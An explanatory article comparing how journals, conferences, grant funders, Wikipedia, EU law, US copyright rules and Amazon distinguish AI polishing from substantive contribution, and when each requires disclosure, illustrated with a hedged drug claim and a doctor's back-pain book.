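# Polishing or contributing: where AI assistance must be disclosed

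## What is polishing, what is contributing, and why do rules separate them?

A language model is an AI system that produces and rewrites text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models set up to carry out a user's requests, and writers use them to correct grammar, shorten paragraphs, translate drafts, suggest arguments and sometimes write the whole document. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, journals, conferences, publishers and exam boards have made rules about which of these uses they accept and which a writer must declare. Many of these rules are lenient about help with wording and strict about help with content.

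Polishing means changing an author's wording without changing the meaning, such as by correcting a verb ending. A substantive contribution supplies or alters a text's claims, arguments, evidence or structure, such as by proposing a hypothesis. In other kinds of work, it may alter what a program does or the choices an analyst makes with data.

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) suggested edits to press releases from nine UK press offices to see whether more careful wording would carry through into the news. For the control group, they suggested a synonym for a word unrelated to the main claim, such as "drink" for "beverage". This edit is pure polishing because it doesn't change what readers learn about the study.

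Suppose an author asks an assistant to tighten the sentence "The drug may reduce relapse in some patients," and gets back "The drug reduces relapse." The new version is half as long and reads better, but it claims more. The assistant has removed two hedges, which are words that limit a claim. Without "may," the sentence presents a possibility as a fact, and without "in some patients," the effect seems to extend to everyone who takes the drug.

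Readers notice such differences. Adams and colleagues grouped causal phrases using earlier findings on which ones readers tell apart. They classed "may increase" as cautious and both "can increase" and "increases" as strong. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* uses a finer, seven-point scale, which puts "might increase" two steps below "increases", with "can increase" in between. So an edit from "can reduce" to "reduces" changes the claim's strength on the seven-point scale but not in Adams and colleagues' grouping.

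The stronger sentence might even be right. Adams and colleagues recommended plain causal verbs for experiments and hedged ones for observational studies, so if the drug sentence reports a good randomised trial, "reduces" could be fair (though "in some patients" may still be needed). But deciding that requires knowing the study. Whoever picks the verb is judging the evidence, even if the request was only for better style.

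In practice, the two kinds of help are hard to request separately. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) describes an informal comparison of his own in which the prompts "check grammar, spelling, and similar" and "edit manuscript" produced nearly identical revisions. A larger study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), found evidence of meaning drift, an unrequested change in a text's claims caused by rewording. Models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when the prompt asked only for grammar edits.

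Authors do not always notice the change when they approve the text. The organisers of the computational-linguistics conference ACL (2023) warned that authors who are not fluent enough to notice when the text doesn't match their intended ideas might do better with simpler, more accurate English of their own. Small changes, such as a missing "may", are easy to miss. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on accountability in work shared between people and AI, cites findings that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of a project and more on small decisions that users do not always recognise.

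### Permission and disclosure

Rules on AI help can draw two lines, although people often speak of only one. A permission line separates allowed uses from forbidden ones, and a disclosure line separates uses an author must declare from those the author may leave unmentioned. The difference matters most to an author who is unsure how to class an edit. If only disclosure is at stake, the author can comply by declaring the edit, but declaring a forbidden use does not make it allowed.

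A rule can draw a permission line without a disclosure line, or the reverse. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew only a permission line in its *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023). Authors could not submit generated text but could use a model to polish text they had written, and the policy stated no duty to declare the polishing. A journal policy quoted by Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* draws only a disclosure line. It requires authors to declare any use "beyond basic manuscript refinement", and gives copyediting and formatting as examples of refinement. The quoted sentence forbids nothing, but it contains a copyediting exemption, a clause that frees language correction from a ban or from disclosure.

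According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), the rules that the Science journals adopted in November 2023 let authors use AI as a writing aid if they declared it, but required the editors' explicit permission for AI-generated images. Journals rarely choose to have neither requirement. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, classified the policies of 5,114 journals and found two that allowed AI use without mandatory disclosure. Another 1,529 had no identifiable policy on AI use.

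A policy that permits polishing may still require authors to disclose it. The *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*, which govern the journals of the American Astronomical Society (AAS), let authors use a model to make their language clearer but require them to disclose any such use.

Authors may disclose AI use to editors, readers, or both. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 commentary, proposes that authors tell editors about every use and tell readers only in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science. The *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the STM Association, a trade body of scholarly publishers, classifies the kinds of use and leaves each publisher to consider whether authors should declare them at submission, in the published article, or both. An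 author might therefore need to tell the editor about some grammar correction without having to tell readers.

### What the rules protect

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) give several reasons for disclosure: fair credit, the information readers need to evaluate and reproduce a study, accountability when something goes wrong, and trust that the research met proper standards. Trust seems to depend largely on the other three. They are writing about AI systems that carry out research tasks independently, but their reasons also apply to editing. Schools and exam boards also want a mark to reflect the student's skill accurately. These concerns lead to different lines between polishing and contributing, as the drug sentence shows.

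Someone who cares about credit will look for ideas and effort. The ACL organisers suggested acknowledging a model if its output seemed to the authors to be a new research idea that would earn a human colleague an acknowledgement or co-authorship. A contributor of both ideas and text seemed to them to be a co-author by definition, which a model cannot be. Ordinary intuitions are more graded. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers how much authorship credit a writing partner deserved in various scenarios, telling some that the partner was an AI system and others that it was a colleague. The answers varied with the type and amount of contribution and with who took the initiative, and the AI consistently got less credit than the human for equivalent work. If credit comes in degrees, it offers no obvious point at which polishing stops.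 It is also almost no help with the drug sentence, since no one deserves credit for striking out four words.

The same four words matter a great deal for accountability. Resnik and colleagues argue that a person must answer for faulty data or analyses because current AI systems are not moral agents and cannot. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), likewise makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped to generate. If accountability is the concern, the important distinction is whether the author has checked the text. An author who verifies every claim in a paragraph drafted by a model meets that standard, but one who accepts a grammar edit without reading it does not. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to conduct research with AI without reviewing its output, and US federal regulations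 allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness.

Disclosure helps here mainly by leaving investigators a record, but it cannot settle who is to blame. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues more generally that tracing contributions may show where AI shaped a judgement, but that responsibility for the resulting harm depends on the obligations and norms of the setting.

A reader weighing the evidence wants to know about anything that could have changed the findings. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* therefore proposes detailed disclosure when AI is used in statistical analysis or interpretation. It suggests that mandatory statements about grammar and spelling checks add little and may be unfair to people who rely on such tools for language support. On this view, an AI-run analysis needs declaring even if a human typed every sentence of the paper. The drug sentence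 is harder to classify because the author asked for language editing and would honestly report it as that, yet the edit affected the finding. A note that "AI was used to improve readability" would not tell a reader that the edit had removed the word "may".

In education, the rules can prohibit even polishing. The UK's Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards, requires students to submit work in their own words. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), a student who properly acknowledges AI material may avoid a charge of malpractice, but earns no marks where the AI did what the student was supposed to show they could do. In one case in the document, an A Level Art and Design candidate researched in their own language and used DeepL, a translation tool, to put the material into English without acknowledging it. Translation is supposed to preserve content,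 so by the definitions above it is closer to polishing than to contributing. But the candidate got zero for the component because it had become unclear which ideas, knowledge and understanding were their own. ICML's organisers, by contrast, were concerned with research papers and had listed machine translation among the ordinary assistive tools that authors use.

Peer review is the reverse of the exam case, because the conference wants the reviewer's judgement and the wording is incidental. One option in ICML's *LLM Policy* for reviewers therefore lets them use a model to polish the final review, but not to evaluate the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

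Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 journal editors, mostly in health professions education. All thought that authors must disclose substantial use of AI, but they defined "substantial" differently. Some put the threshold at intellectual work, and one called the distinction "a very gray line". They also disagreed about the purpose of disclosure. Some wanted enough detail to replicate the work, while another pointed out that the same prompt, entered twice, gives different responses.

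### The bans of 2023 and their retreat

The distinction entered the rules quickly, through policies that are no longer in force. In January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, ICML's call for papers prohibited text generated by a large language model unless it was part of the paper's experimental analysis. After authors asked questions, the programme chairs clarified that the ban covered text "produced entirely" by a model and did not stop anyone from editing or polishing text they had written themselves. They compared such editing to using Grammarly or autocorrect.

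They imposed the ban out of caution. They worried about plagiarism, nobody could yet say who owned generated text, and there had been no time to study the effects on reviewing. They did not plan to run detection software, and would look into a paper only if someone raised a significant concern about it. James Vincent, reporting on the ban for The Verge, asked where to draw the line between editing and writing. The clarification doesn't really answer this question, because it mentions only "light editing" and text produced entirely by a model, and a paragraph that an author drafted and a model then rewrote throughout is neither.

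The ACL organisers addressed the problem the same month by considering different cases. Authors did not need to disclose tools that helped only with language. Authors who used a model to describe widely known background had to specify where they had done so and convince reviewers that they had checked the text. The organisers discouraged using a model to supply both new ideas and new text, but let authors argue for an exception.

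The Science journals went further than either. Their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced in Science on 27 January 2023 that authors could use no AI-generated text, figures or images, and that a violation would count as scientific misconduct comparable to altering images. Authors already certified that their work was original, and he considered text from ChatGPT to be plagiarised from ChatGPT. His editorial had no exemption for polishing. He wrote that the work must "come from—and be expressed by" the human brain, which makes the wording part of the author's job. The two bans looked alike but rested on different ideas of what an author does, because ICML's chairs had accepted that a tool could legitimately help with wording.

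Science was an outlier even then. In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy found that every other policy he surveyed allowed AI-generated content if authors acknowledged it. On 16 November 2023 the Science journals reversed their ban. Times Higher Education reported that authors now had to note their AI use in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and to disclose the tool, its version and the full prompt. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained that they had been restrictive while they waited to see which uses scientists would come to consider permissible. They also cited changes in advice from several editors' organisations, including the ICMJE.

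Most journals with an AI policy permit AI use if it is disclosed. He and Bu classified policies from January 2025 and found that 3,556 journals permitted AI use on this condition and 27 banned it. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of these had previously had no policy.

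## What do journals, conferences, funders and Wikipedia allow without disclosure?

Most journals with an AI policy require disclosure, but an author still has to work out which uses count. Suppose a researcher asks ChatGPT to clarify a clumsy paragraph she wrote for a paper's discussion section, reads the result and puts it in the manuscript. PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, does not require her to disclose this. The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, requires a statement naming the tool, its version and its manufacturer. If she were editing an English Wikipedia article, the rewrite would probably break the rules.

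The rules differ partly because bodies define exemptions differently. Some exempt certain tools, such as spelling checkers, while others exempt certain tasks, usually copyediting. Some publishers require disclosure only when the AI's contribution passes a threshold, and a few exempt nothing.

### Tools that need no mention

Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes generative systems, which create content from scratch using only a prompt, from more limited tools that work on text a person has already written, such as those for spelling correction, grammar checking and translation. Authors must fully disclose their use of generative tools, including what they used them for and where in the paper. The journal aims to be consistent with the policies of the Association for Computing Machinery, which also runs many computer science conferences.

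This distinction was easier to apply when a program that corrected spelling could do little else. ChatGPT can correct the commas in a page someone else wrote or write a whole page from a one-line prompt. The researcher used a generative tool to correct her own paragraph, so the distinction doesn't clearly settle whether she must disclose it. Since the journal gives large language models as its example of generative AI, she would be safer disclosing.

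Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, does not apply its *Generative AI policies for journals* to the spelling and grammar checkers in word processors. Many reference managers now have generative options, so Elsevier's rule for them depends on which feature an author used. Authors must disclose using AI to select or edit references, but not organising them without the generative option. Word processors can also combine generative and older features, and an author may not know which one suggested a change.

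Elsevier also exempts specialist assistive technology for disabled authors, provided they use it solely for accessibility.

### Tasks that need no mention

Other publishers base their rules on what the author used AI to do. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*, which applies to all its journals, requires no disclosure of AI use "to rephrase content for clarity or conciseness", or to correct spelling and grammar. This matches the researcher's request almost word for word. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* likewise treats making human-written text more concise as copyediting, which authors need not declare. The ACL organisers also exempted tools that helped only with language at their 2023 conference.

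According to PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics*, the PLOS exemption is in a list of frequently asked questions, which PLOS added when it revised its AI policy in 2026. The main text of the policy is stricter. It requires authors to disclose any AI use to "generate or revise content", and rephrasing a paragraph is surely revising it. An author who read only the main text would conclude that she had to disclose the edit. PLOS was still explaining the changes on 2 December 2026, when Routledge (2026) published *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* to give authors more clarity about disclosure.

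An exemption for language help can be broad. Under its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal on the platform of Université Paris Cité does not require authors to disclose the use of AI for translation or of tools that make "significant changes to the tone and form of the original text". The journal strongly advises authors against using AI for any other kind of writing.

These exemptions depend on what an author asks a model to do, but the edit may go beyond the request. In the drug example, the author asked only for conciseness, so the edit looks exempt at PLOS even though it strengthened her claim. PLOS also makes authors responsible for ensuring that every statement of results or conclusions represents their own ideas, so she failed in that duty if she missed the change. But she did not have to disclose that a model had edited the sentence, and an editor would have no particular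 reason to check it.

NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network released new guidance in August 2026. According to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), a summary by a company that sells editing to researchers, authors need not disclose using AI for standard checks of grammar, syntax and spelling if a human drafted the text, but they must disclose using it to translate text or rewrite paragraphs for clarity. This settles the researcher's case but leaves smaller ones open, such as a tool that rewrites a single awkward sentence while checking its syntax.

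The same guidance prohibits some uses of AI even if they are declared. Editage reports that authors may not use AI to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor, online comments or replies to peer reviewers, after editors saw more AI-assisted opinion pieces from people without expertise in the subject. *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), from the rheumatology news site RheumNow, summarizes the ban on opinion pieces and letters as a ban on *generating* them. Neither "draft" nor "generate" clearly covers an author who writes her own letter and asks a model to improve the English, and declaring the edit would not settle whether it is allowed.

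### Thresholds of effect

Publishers can also base disclosure on how much the AI contributed. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* (December 2025 version) requires disclosure when a tool's output has "significantly contributed to any part" of a manuscript, but exempts "simple proofreading and copy-editing". Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in September 2026 after its own survey found widespread uncertainty about what to disclose. It now expects authors to disclose "any significant use" of AI tools, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026).

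"Significant" might refer to the amount of text or to its importance. The drug edit removed only four words, but those words limited the paper's main finding. De Gruyter Brill's two clauses also don't cover edits that go beyond simple copy-editing without contributing significantly. A full rewrite of one paragraph is probably such an edit, and two honest authors could easily disagree about whether to disclose it.

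Elsevier doesn't require authors to declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but it asks them to disclose when a tool makes "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". Authors can check for such changes by comparing the drafts from before and after they used the tool. Nearly any paragraph that a chatbot has rewritten for clarity will need disclosure.

The test measures form, though. If a model changes "It was nurses who recorded relapses each month" to "Nurses recorded relapses each month", the structure changes but the claim stays the same. The drug edit leaves the subject, verb and object in place but makes the claim much stronger. That goes beyond a basic grammar check, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a substantive change to sentence *structure*. The test may therefore pick up harmless edits more reliably than ones that alter a finding.

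### No exemption for language

The ICMJE, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets no threshold below which AI use can go undisclosed. Under the section on AI that the ICMJE (2026) added in January, authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, whether they used it for editing or for preparing a manuscript. Its advice to journal editors, *C. Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, describes spell-checking and grammar correction with AI as "generally viewed as acceptable", but authors should still report them. It also advises editors to ask about AI use and to bear in mind that some authors will not admit to it.

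Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, has moved from an exemption to much the same position. An older version of its guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, told authors they did not need to declare "AI assisted copy editing". It defined this as improving the readability and style of human-written text and removing errors of grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. Including tone is odd because hedging is part of tone, so a model that "corrected" a hesitant tone could change the strength of a claim and stay within the definition.

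The current version, Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, reverses the earlier position and says that authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing in an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. The publisher announced the wider framework on 10 September 2026. In *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (2026), it said it wanted declarations to support transparency and informed assessment, while accepting that many uses of AI are now routine.

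The framework sorts uses by risk, and explicitly not by type of tool, according to *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary of it on one journal's website. Green uses support expression or efficiency without introducing new intellectual content. Amber uses may influence interpretation, framing or emphasis, and need more human checking. Polishing the language is green, but "extensive copy editing or writing support" is amber. The researcher's paragraph could be either, depending on how much ChatGPT changed. The drug edit fits the general description of amber, because removing "may" alters the emphasis of a finding. But a request to tighten a sentence sounds green, so an author can only classify the edit after reading it closely.

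Springer Nature now wants a declaration in both cases, so the classification matters less. Authors still have to classify an edit to decide how carefully to check it, but no longer to decide whether to mention it. The framework's wording is softer for green uses, where it says disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", while the publisher's guidance on copy editing says authors should declare it.

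Springer Nature's red category covers uses that it does not permit. One example is generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions with AI and presenting them as human work, which suggests that the use might be acceptable if the author declared it. But the press release lists using AI to generate conclusions as forbidden, without mentioning how the author presents them.

Some journals base their AI disclosure rule on the practice for human editing. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials*, the instructions for one of its journals, has authors declare AI-generated text as they would any other language-editing service, for example in the acknowledgements or a footnote. This gives authors a clear precedent only if they already acknowledge paid editors.

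The table below applies these rules to the researcher's rewritten paragraph.

| Publisher or body | What authors may leave unmentioned | What the researcher must do |
|---|---|---|
| PLOS | Corrections, and rephrasing for clarity or conciseness | Nothing |
| De Gruyter Brill | Simple proofreading and copy-editing | Disclose if the output "significantly contributed" |
| OUP, as reported by Research Information | Use that is not "significant" | Disclose if she considers the rewrite significant |
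| Elsevier | Basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks | Disclose, if sentence structure or organisation changed substantively |
| JAMA Network, as summarised by Editage | Standard grammar, syntax and spelling checks | Disclose the tool, version, manufacturer and what it did |
| Programming Journal | Limited tools that work on human-written text | Probably disclose, because ChatGPT is a generative system |
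| Springer Nature | No exemption for copy editing | Declare the edit at the end of the paper |
| ICMJE | No exemption for grammar correction | Disclose the tool and its purpose |

Papers often go to several journals before one accepts them. If PLOS rejects the researcher's paper and she sends it to a JAMA journal, she will need to report an edit she had no reason to record at the time. Elsevier advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and De Gruyter Brill recommends documenting AI use from the start. STM, the publishers' trade body, recommends that publishers encourage authors to declare what they used and how in ambiguous cases. Declaring the edit is the safest choice under all these policies for an author who does not yet know where the paper will appear.

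### Grant applications

That advice is less useful with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, because its 2025 rule limits how much AI applicants may use. NIH (2025) announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI", or containing sections substantially developed by AI, as applicants' original ideas. One such section is therefore enough to break the rule, even if the applicant wrote the rest. The rule has applied since the receipt date of 25 September 2025, and NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that NIH will not consider such applications at all. Applicants may still use AI in "limited aspects" to reduce administrative burden.

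Neither "substantially" nor "developed" has an obvious measure. The reference to original ideas suggests that NIH cares about where the science came from. But UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* tells the university's staff that the rule covers applications "substantially generated" by AI, which sounds more like a rule about text. If a scientist works out a project alone and has a model turn her notes into prose, the rule would cover her application only on the second reading, because she developed the ideas but the model generated most of the text. If a model proposes the project and she writes it up by hand, the rule would cover it only on the first.

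Having a model rewrite one paragraph for clarity should be safe on either reading. Having it rewrite every paragraph of a section is riskier, because on the textual reading the model may have generated most of the words. The uncertainty matters because of the penalties. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles research misconduct, and UCSF warns that awards may be terminated.

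### The English Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's copyediting exemption is narrower than most publishers'. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that volunteer editors of the English-language site accepted a rule against using language models to create articles on 20 March 2026, after months of heated debate and several earlier attempts at restrictions. More and more reports to administrators had concerned language models, and editors were struggling to keep up.

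Wikipedia prohibits using a model to generate *or rewrite* article content, because the resulting text often violates its core content policies. The rule has two exceptions. The first, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), lets editors use a model to suggest "basic copyedits to their own writing" and adopt some of the suggestions after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. The second covers translating articles from other languages. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*, the translator must know both languages well enough to catch errors.

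Wikipedia seems to have narrowed its copyediting exception soon after adopting it. A copy of its guideline on writing articles with large language models, apparently with the earlier wording, allows models to suggest "refinements", while the text that Boing Boing quoted on 27 March has "basic copyedits" instead. A clearer version of a clumsy paragraph is a refinement but hardly a basic copyedit, and the rule otherwise prohibits rewriting, so the researcher would probably be in breach. Editors should generally follow the page, but it allows exceptions because it is a "content guideline".

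The words "their own writing" also matter more on Wikipedia than they would in a journal, because many people write each article. An editor polishing a whole page with AI will mostly be changing other people's sentences, which the exception does not cover, even for fixing commas.

The exception comes with a warning that models can go beyond a request and change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it. Editors can check for this. If a Wikipedia article cites a study for the claim that a drug may reduce relapse in some patients, and a model changes this to "The drug reduces relapse", anyone can open the study and see that the new sentence overstates the finding. The editor's approval doesn't make the sentence acceptable. A journal article reports its authors' own findings, so a reader who sees only the finished sentence may have no earlier text to compare it with.

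Other Wikipedias set their own rules. Engadget reports that the Spanish site has banned language models completely, even for refining or translating text. The English Wikipedia's rule was motivated by more than accuracy. An administrator with the username Chaotic Enby described it as a pushback against companies forcing AI on people, and hoped that other online communities would decide for themselves how much AI to accept.

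### The case for exempting language help

A complete ban like the Spanish one would be hard on scientists, who mostly have to publish in English whatever language they work in. *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science* (Amano et al., 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Non-native speakers, especially early in their careers, reported spending more time than native speakers on reading and writing papers in English. They also reported rejections because of their English about two and a half times as often. These figures are the scientists' own estimates and come from one field, and an author may not always know why a paper was rejected. But the extra hours spent on grammar are a burden unrelated to the quality of the research.

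The ICMJE describes AI as potentially very helpful to people who are not writing in their primary language. The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) give support for non-native speakers as their first example of a positive use. A language model also offers some of the help of a paid editor to authors who can't afford one.

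This is a strong argument for permitting AI polishing, but it supports an exemption from disclosure only if declaring the help is itself a burden. The ICMJE welcomes the help and also asks authors to report it. Writing one extra sentence is not much work. Disclosure would be a heavier burden if reviewers thought less of papers that included it, and that burden would fall mostly on the authors who needed the help. Many of the researchers in OUP's survey feared that disclosure would count against them. PLOS assures authors that it will not affect editorial decisions, and exempts language editing anyway.

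The current exemptions also treat similar authors differently. Suppose one Brazilian scientist drafts a paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it, while a colleague writes rough English and has a model rewrite it. PLOS requires neither to declare this, while the JAMA Network, according to Editage, requires both to. Elsevier requires the first to disclose, but the second only if the model substantively changed her sentence structure or organisation. Programming Journal counts translation software among its limited tools, so the first author may have less to declare than the second, even though a model chose every English word in the translated paper.

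The ACL organisers pointed out that an author who struggles with English may not notice when an edit changes the meaning, and no disclosure rule removes that difficulty. For translations, Elsevier says that someone with a good understanding of both languages and of the science should check the text. That would protect the meaning, but it brings back some of the expense that using a model was supposed to save.

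Disclosure can also help authors who use machine translation. PLOS doesn't require them to declare it but recommends doing so, because an editor who finds strange terminology can then attribute it to the software instead of suspecting something worse.

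## How do laws and book publishers define assistance that need not be labelled?

Journals and Wikipedia make rules only for people who write for them, but laws apply more widely. Since August 2026, an EU law has required companies that offer language models in Europe to mark the models' output, with an exception for editing. In the United States, people who register a copyright must consider which parts of the work AI produced. Amazon and the Authors Guild, an organisation for American writers, have set limits on what counts as help.

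Two pages of an imaginary book, a doctor's popular guide to back pain, can test these rules. The doctor asks an AI assistant to make one page livelier, and it rewrites nearly every sentence without changing any claim. She asks it to tidy another page lightly, and it changes only a few words but turns "Bed rest does not speed recovery" into "Bed rest speeds recovery". The first page has only been polished, though heavily, while the second now gives readers bad advice.

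### Marking AI output in the EU

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its transparency rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, require providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. The mark is machine-readable, so readers don't see it on the page but can check for it with a detection tool.

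The duty does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input "or the semantics thereof" (its meaning). This copyediting exemption refers directly to meaning, unlike Elsevier's test of sentence structure.

The Act doesn't define standard editing, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication, for example through small edits to grammar, readability or format, and creates nothing new. An edit is no longer standard if it makes material changes that affect the content's "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the Act.

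The reversed page needs a mark under this definition, however few words changed. The reworded page probably needs one too, because a livelier page has a different style. This is less certain because the Commission's examples require marking for paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning", and the doctor's meaning is intact. But the guidelines also count an alteration as substantial if it significantly changes either the input or its semantics, so the stricter reading seems more likely.

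The final guidelines exempt AI translations from marking, even though translation replaces every word. The draft had required marking for them, according to the law firm Covington. If the doctor wrote her page in Spanish and had a model translate it, the English text would not need a mark, but a model's thorough rewrite of her own English probably would.

The exemption is also hard for providers to apply, because the same assistant makes light edits and writes whole drafts, and the European Commission exempts only output in which the system made minor changes. A provider that wants to use the exemption must automatically sort minor edits from larger ones, but a system that dropped the word "not" by mistake is unlikely to detect the change in meaning. Marking every output would avoid this problem, but the mark would no longer distinguish text with a corrected comma from a page the model wrote.

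The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. It states that it adds no new duties. For plain text, signatories use a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. They may leave it out of passages shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words), the word fragments that models process, because text this short rarely carries a watermark reliably. If the doctor pasted in only her sentence about bed rest, the reversed version could come back without a watermark.

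The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty now applies to both. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July. The duty does not cover computer code. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

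### Published text that a person has reviewed

Article 50 has a separate rule for deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI professionally. If they publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must tell readers with a visible label, not just a hidden watermark.

The rule has no exception for standard editing, but it exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Because the exemption depends on accountability rather than on how much of the text AI wrote, a newspaper would not have to label an article written entirely by a model if an editor had properly checked it.

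Under the European Commission's standard for the review, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Spelling corrections, automated reviews and quick approvals by an editor don't count.

Public health is a matter of public interest, so the rule probably covers the doctor's book. In the Commission's examples, the rule does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, but it does cover a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. The guidelines do not expressly require the reviewer to be someone other than the author. If the doctor checks the facts on both pages and takes responsibility for them, neither page needs a label. The check should also reveal the false claim about bed rest. If she only proofreads the pages, she has not met the standard, and both may need labels.

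The timing of the review also matters, because under the guidelines any substantive AI intervention after the review voids the exception. Suppose the doctor approves the manuscript and her publisher then uses an AI assistant for a final tidy, which removes the "not". The book would then need a label, but the publisher might not know that anything substantive had changed. Text that AI has "reformulated" after sign-off counts as manipulated under the guidelines, but it is unclear whether a rewording that leaves every claim intact is substantive.

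The guidelines give academic peer review as an example of human review, so a peer-reviewed paper will often need no label under EU law, even if the journal requires the authors to disclose their AI use. But if the publisher copyedits the accepted paper with AI, it has the same problem as the doctor's publisher.

Translation has a narrower exemption from labelling than from marking. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of an article among the texts that need no label because a person reviewed them. This implies that an unreviewed translation would need a visible label, even though the translation system's provider need not mark its output.

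### Copyright registration in the United States

American authors generally have to register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue someone for copying it. The Office's 2023 guidance, described in a legal commentary on Mondaq, asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a *de minimis* amount, meaning an amount too small to matter, and to briefly describe what the human author contributed. Authors who disclose AI material keep their rights in the parts they wrote themselves, but knowingly concealing it puts the registration at risk.

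Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, but not the ideas or facts themselves. This makes the Office's rule almost the opposite of one based on meaning. The doctor should probably disclose the few hundred words that a model chose for the reworded page, even though every claim is hers. The reversed page now tells patients to stay in bed, but she has nothing to declare because the model supplied only a handful of words, and copyright does not protect words and short phrases.

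The U.S. Copyright Office explained its position more fully in a report on 29 January 2025. It concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, for example, when the author's own work remains perceptible in the output (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The Office also concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control to make them authors of the result.

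The doctor gave the assistant a finished page as well as a prompt, so she can still claim any of her examples, phrases and order of presentation that survive the rewrite. Her claim to the new sentences is weaker, because her instruction to "make this livelier" left the choice of words to the model.

The doctor might reply that the assistant only improved her writing. The Copyright Office's report does protect authors who use AI as an aid. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, a law firm's summary, quotes the report's contrast between "assistive uses that enhance human expression" and AI used "as a stand-in for human creativity". A grammar check is clearly assistive. A complete rewording could fit either description, because it enhances the doctor's page by replacing her expression with the model's. The Office decides such questions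 case by case, without a fixed percentage.

In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register an image for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author. The court held that an author must be human. It did not have to decide how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had claimed no human contribution in his application.

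### Amazon's two categories

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, began asking authors about AI in September 2023. Its content guidelines require authors to declare AI-generated material but not AI-assisted material. Text is AI-generated if a tool created it, even if the author then edited it substantially. It is AI-assisted if the author created it and used a tool to edit, refine or otherwise improve it.

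This test depends on who wrote the first version. The doctor wrote both of her pages before the assistant changed them, so both are AI-assisted and she does not have to declare either, even if the assistant had replaced every sentence. But if the assistant had drafted a page and the doctor had then replaced every sentence, Amazon would count the page as AI-generated. In principle, two pages with identical wording could fall into different categories depending on who drafted them.

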